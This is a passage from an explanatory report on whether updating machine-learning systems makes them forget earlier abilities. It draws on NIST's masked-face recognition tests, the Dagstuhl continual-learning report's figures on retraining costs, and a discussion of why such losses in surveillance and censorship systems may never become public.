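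In July 2020, NIST published results for 89 algorithms from before the pandemic. Even the best failed to match 5% to 50% of masked faces with uncovered photographs of the same people. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) then added 65 algorithms that developers had submitted since mid-March. They drew digital masks on photographs from US border crossings and compared these with uncovered photographs from immigration applications. They set each algorithm's threshold so that it would wrongly match one in 100,000 pairs of different people when neither face was covered.

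Adapting an algorithm to masked faces might make it worse at recognizing uncovered ones. This can be checked directly for 32 developers, because NIST's results include one version of each developer's algorithm from before mid-March and another from after it. The table shows the share of genuine matches that six of these developers' algorithms missed when a wide, light-blue mask covered part of the nose.

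| Developer | Uncovered, before | Uncovered, after | Masked, before | Masked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | 1.11% | 0.48% | 64.7% | 5.4% |
| Tevian | 0.61% | 0.38% | 50.4% | 5.5% |
| VisionLabs | 0.34% | 0.28% | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Vigilant Solutions | 1.94% | 1.95% | 68.4% | 49.7% |
| Tech5 | 0.45% | 0.37% | 8.4% | 9.4% |
| Sertis | 0.66% | 1.79% | 26.9% | 57.7% |

Errors on masked faces fell for 29 of the 32 developers. Of those 29, 28 also had fewer errors on uncovered faces, while errors for the other, Vigilant Solutions, stayed almost level. Two of the 28 had earlier versions that failed on every photograph, so their improvement means little. Sertis and Awiros got worse on both kinds of face. No developer in this group improved on masked faces while getting clearly worse on uncovered ones.

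This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that naive updating would have been safe. NIST doesn't know how developers trained their algorithms, or even whether they had masks in mind. Some may have added masked faces to their full archive and retrained from scratch. Ngan and colleagues also describe a design that avoids much of the conflict by detecting whether a face is masked, then comparing either the whole face or only the area around the eyes. Errors on uncovered faces might also have fallen further if developers had not worked on masks.

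The choice of algorithms could also have hidden some failures, because developers submit their software voluntarily and can hold back a version that has got worse. NIST points out in *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces* (2020) that a submission isn't necessarily a product in use.

Rank One Computing's June and November 2020 submissions both had an error rate of 0.65% on uncovered faces, but the error rate on masked faces rose from 34.5% to 54.5%. Forgetting could have caused the increase, but so could a new design or a deliberate trade-off. A customer who tested the update only on uncovered faces would have missed the increase.

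Ngan and colleagues also found that when both photographs showed a masked face, most algorithms, old and new, matched strangers 10 to 100 times as often at the same threshold. An owner who stores masked photographs for later comparison therefore needs to test for false matches as well as missed ones.

### How operators retrain

Many operators avoid some forgetting by retraining their models from scratch. *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, a report by Kanan, Mundt and colleagues, describes this as the prevailing way to update foundation models, the large general models on which developers build more specialised ones. The report records a seminar of 23 researchers at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in October 2025.

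An operator can combine the two approaches by fine-tuning one base model for a while and later replacing it with a new one. Replacement discards any damage that built up during fine-tuning, but it preserves old abilities only if the new model's training data still covers them. The operator must also repeat the later stages of training, and customers may have to rewrite their prompts, as the makers of the business search product did. These descriptions come from researchers and individual companies, so they don't show what share of operators use each approach.

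The Dagstuhl report calls retraining from scratch "unsustainable". If an operator collects the same amount of data each month and retrains on the whole archive every time, after a year it has processed 78 months' worth of data, compared with 12 for naive updating. After five years, the totals are 1,830 and 60. Replaying one old example for each new one would bring the five-year total to 120. An operator can process less data by retraining from scratch less often, but its model is then out of date for longer.

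This cost may be unsustainable for a large language model but modest for a small detector. The report does not give the model size at which it becomes unsustainable. One of the report's contributors, Andrew Bagdanov, notes that researchers often advertise continual learning as saving energy without having compared the methods systematically.

Some participants wanted to keep the old data and reduce the computation. Tinne Tuytelaars described work in which better starting weights, regularization and selection of training examples made cumulative retraining about twice as fast, with similar or better results. Christopher Kanan argued that because storage is cheap and computation is scarce, researchers should aim for the most retained and transferable ability per unit of computation instead of the least forgetting. That goal is sensible for a general assistant, but for a detector that faces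 adversaries, it could justify dropping a rare tactic that takes too much computation to retain.

The seminar's participants warned that a full evaluation of a foundation model can cost more than the fine-tuning it is meant to check, and that existing tests cover only a small part of what the model can do. An operator that updates its model several times a day therefore has to choose which old abilities to check each time. A malware or deepfake detector has a narrower task, so its owner can more easily test it against every known tactic.

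### State surveillance and censorship

The measurements above come from commercial services and a voluntary testing programme, not from state surveillance or censorship systems in operation. As with malware scanners, anyone trying to show that an update caused a miss needs access to both versions or results from the same test before and after the update.

Outsiders usually see only that a system's behaviour has changed, not why. If a censorship system starts letting through a phrase it used to block, the model may have forgotten the phrase, or officials may have removed it from a list, changed the policy or reassigned the staff who reviewed such messages. With a camera network, outsiders may not even learn that the system failed to recognise someone.

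People who know that a deployed model has forgotten something have reasons not to disclose it. An agency would not want to advertise a weakness, and its supplier could lose a contract. Someone who has found a way past the system benefits only until the operator finds out. The agency itself may not know about the loss if it tests new versions only on recent cases.

A lack of public reports would be weak evidence that these systems don't forget, because a loss of ability can easily stay hidden if several conditions must be met before it becomes public. Suppose someone must notice the loss, be able to compare the old and new versions, be able to trace the cause to an update and be free to publish. If each condition had an independent 20% chance of being met, a figure invented for illustration, only about one loss in 600 would become public. Even after 100 such losses, there would be an 85% chance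 that the public had heard of none.
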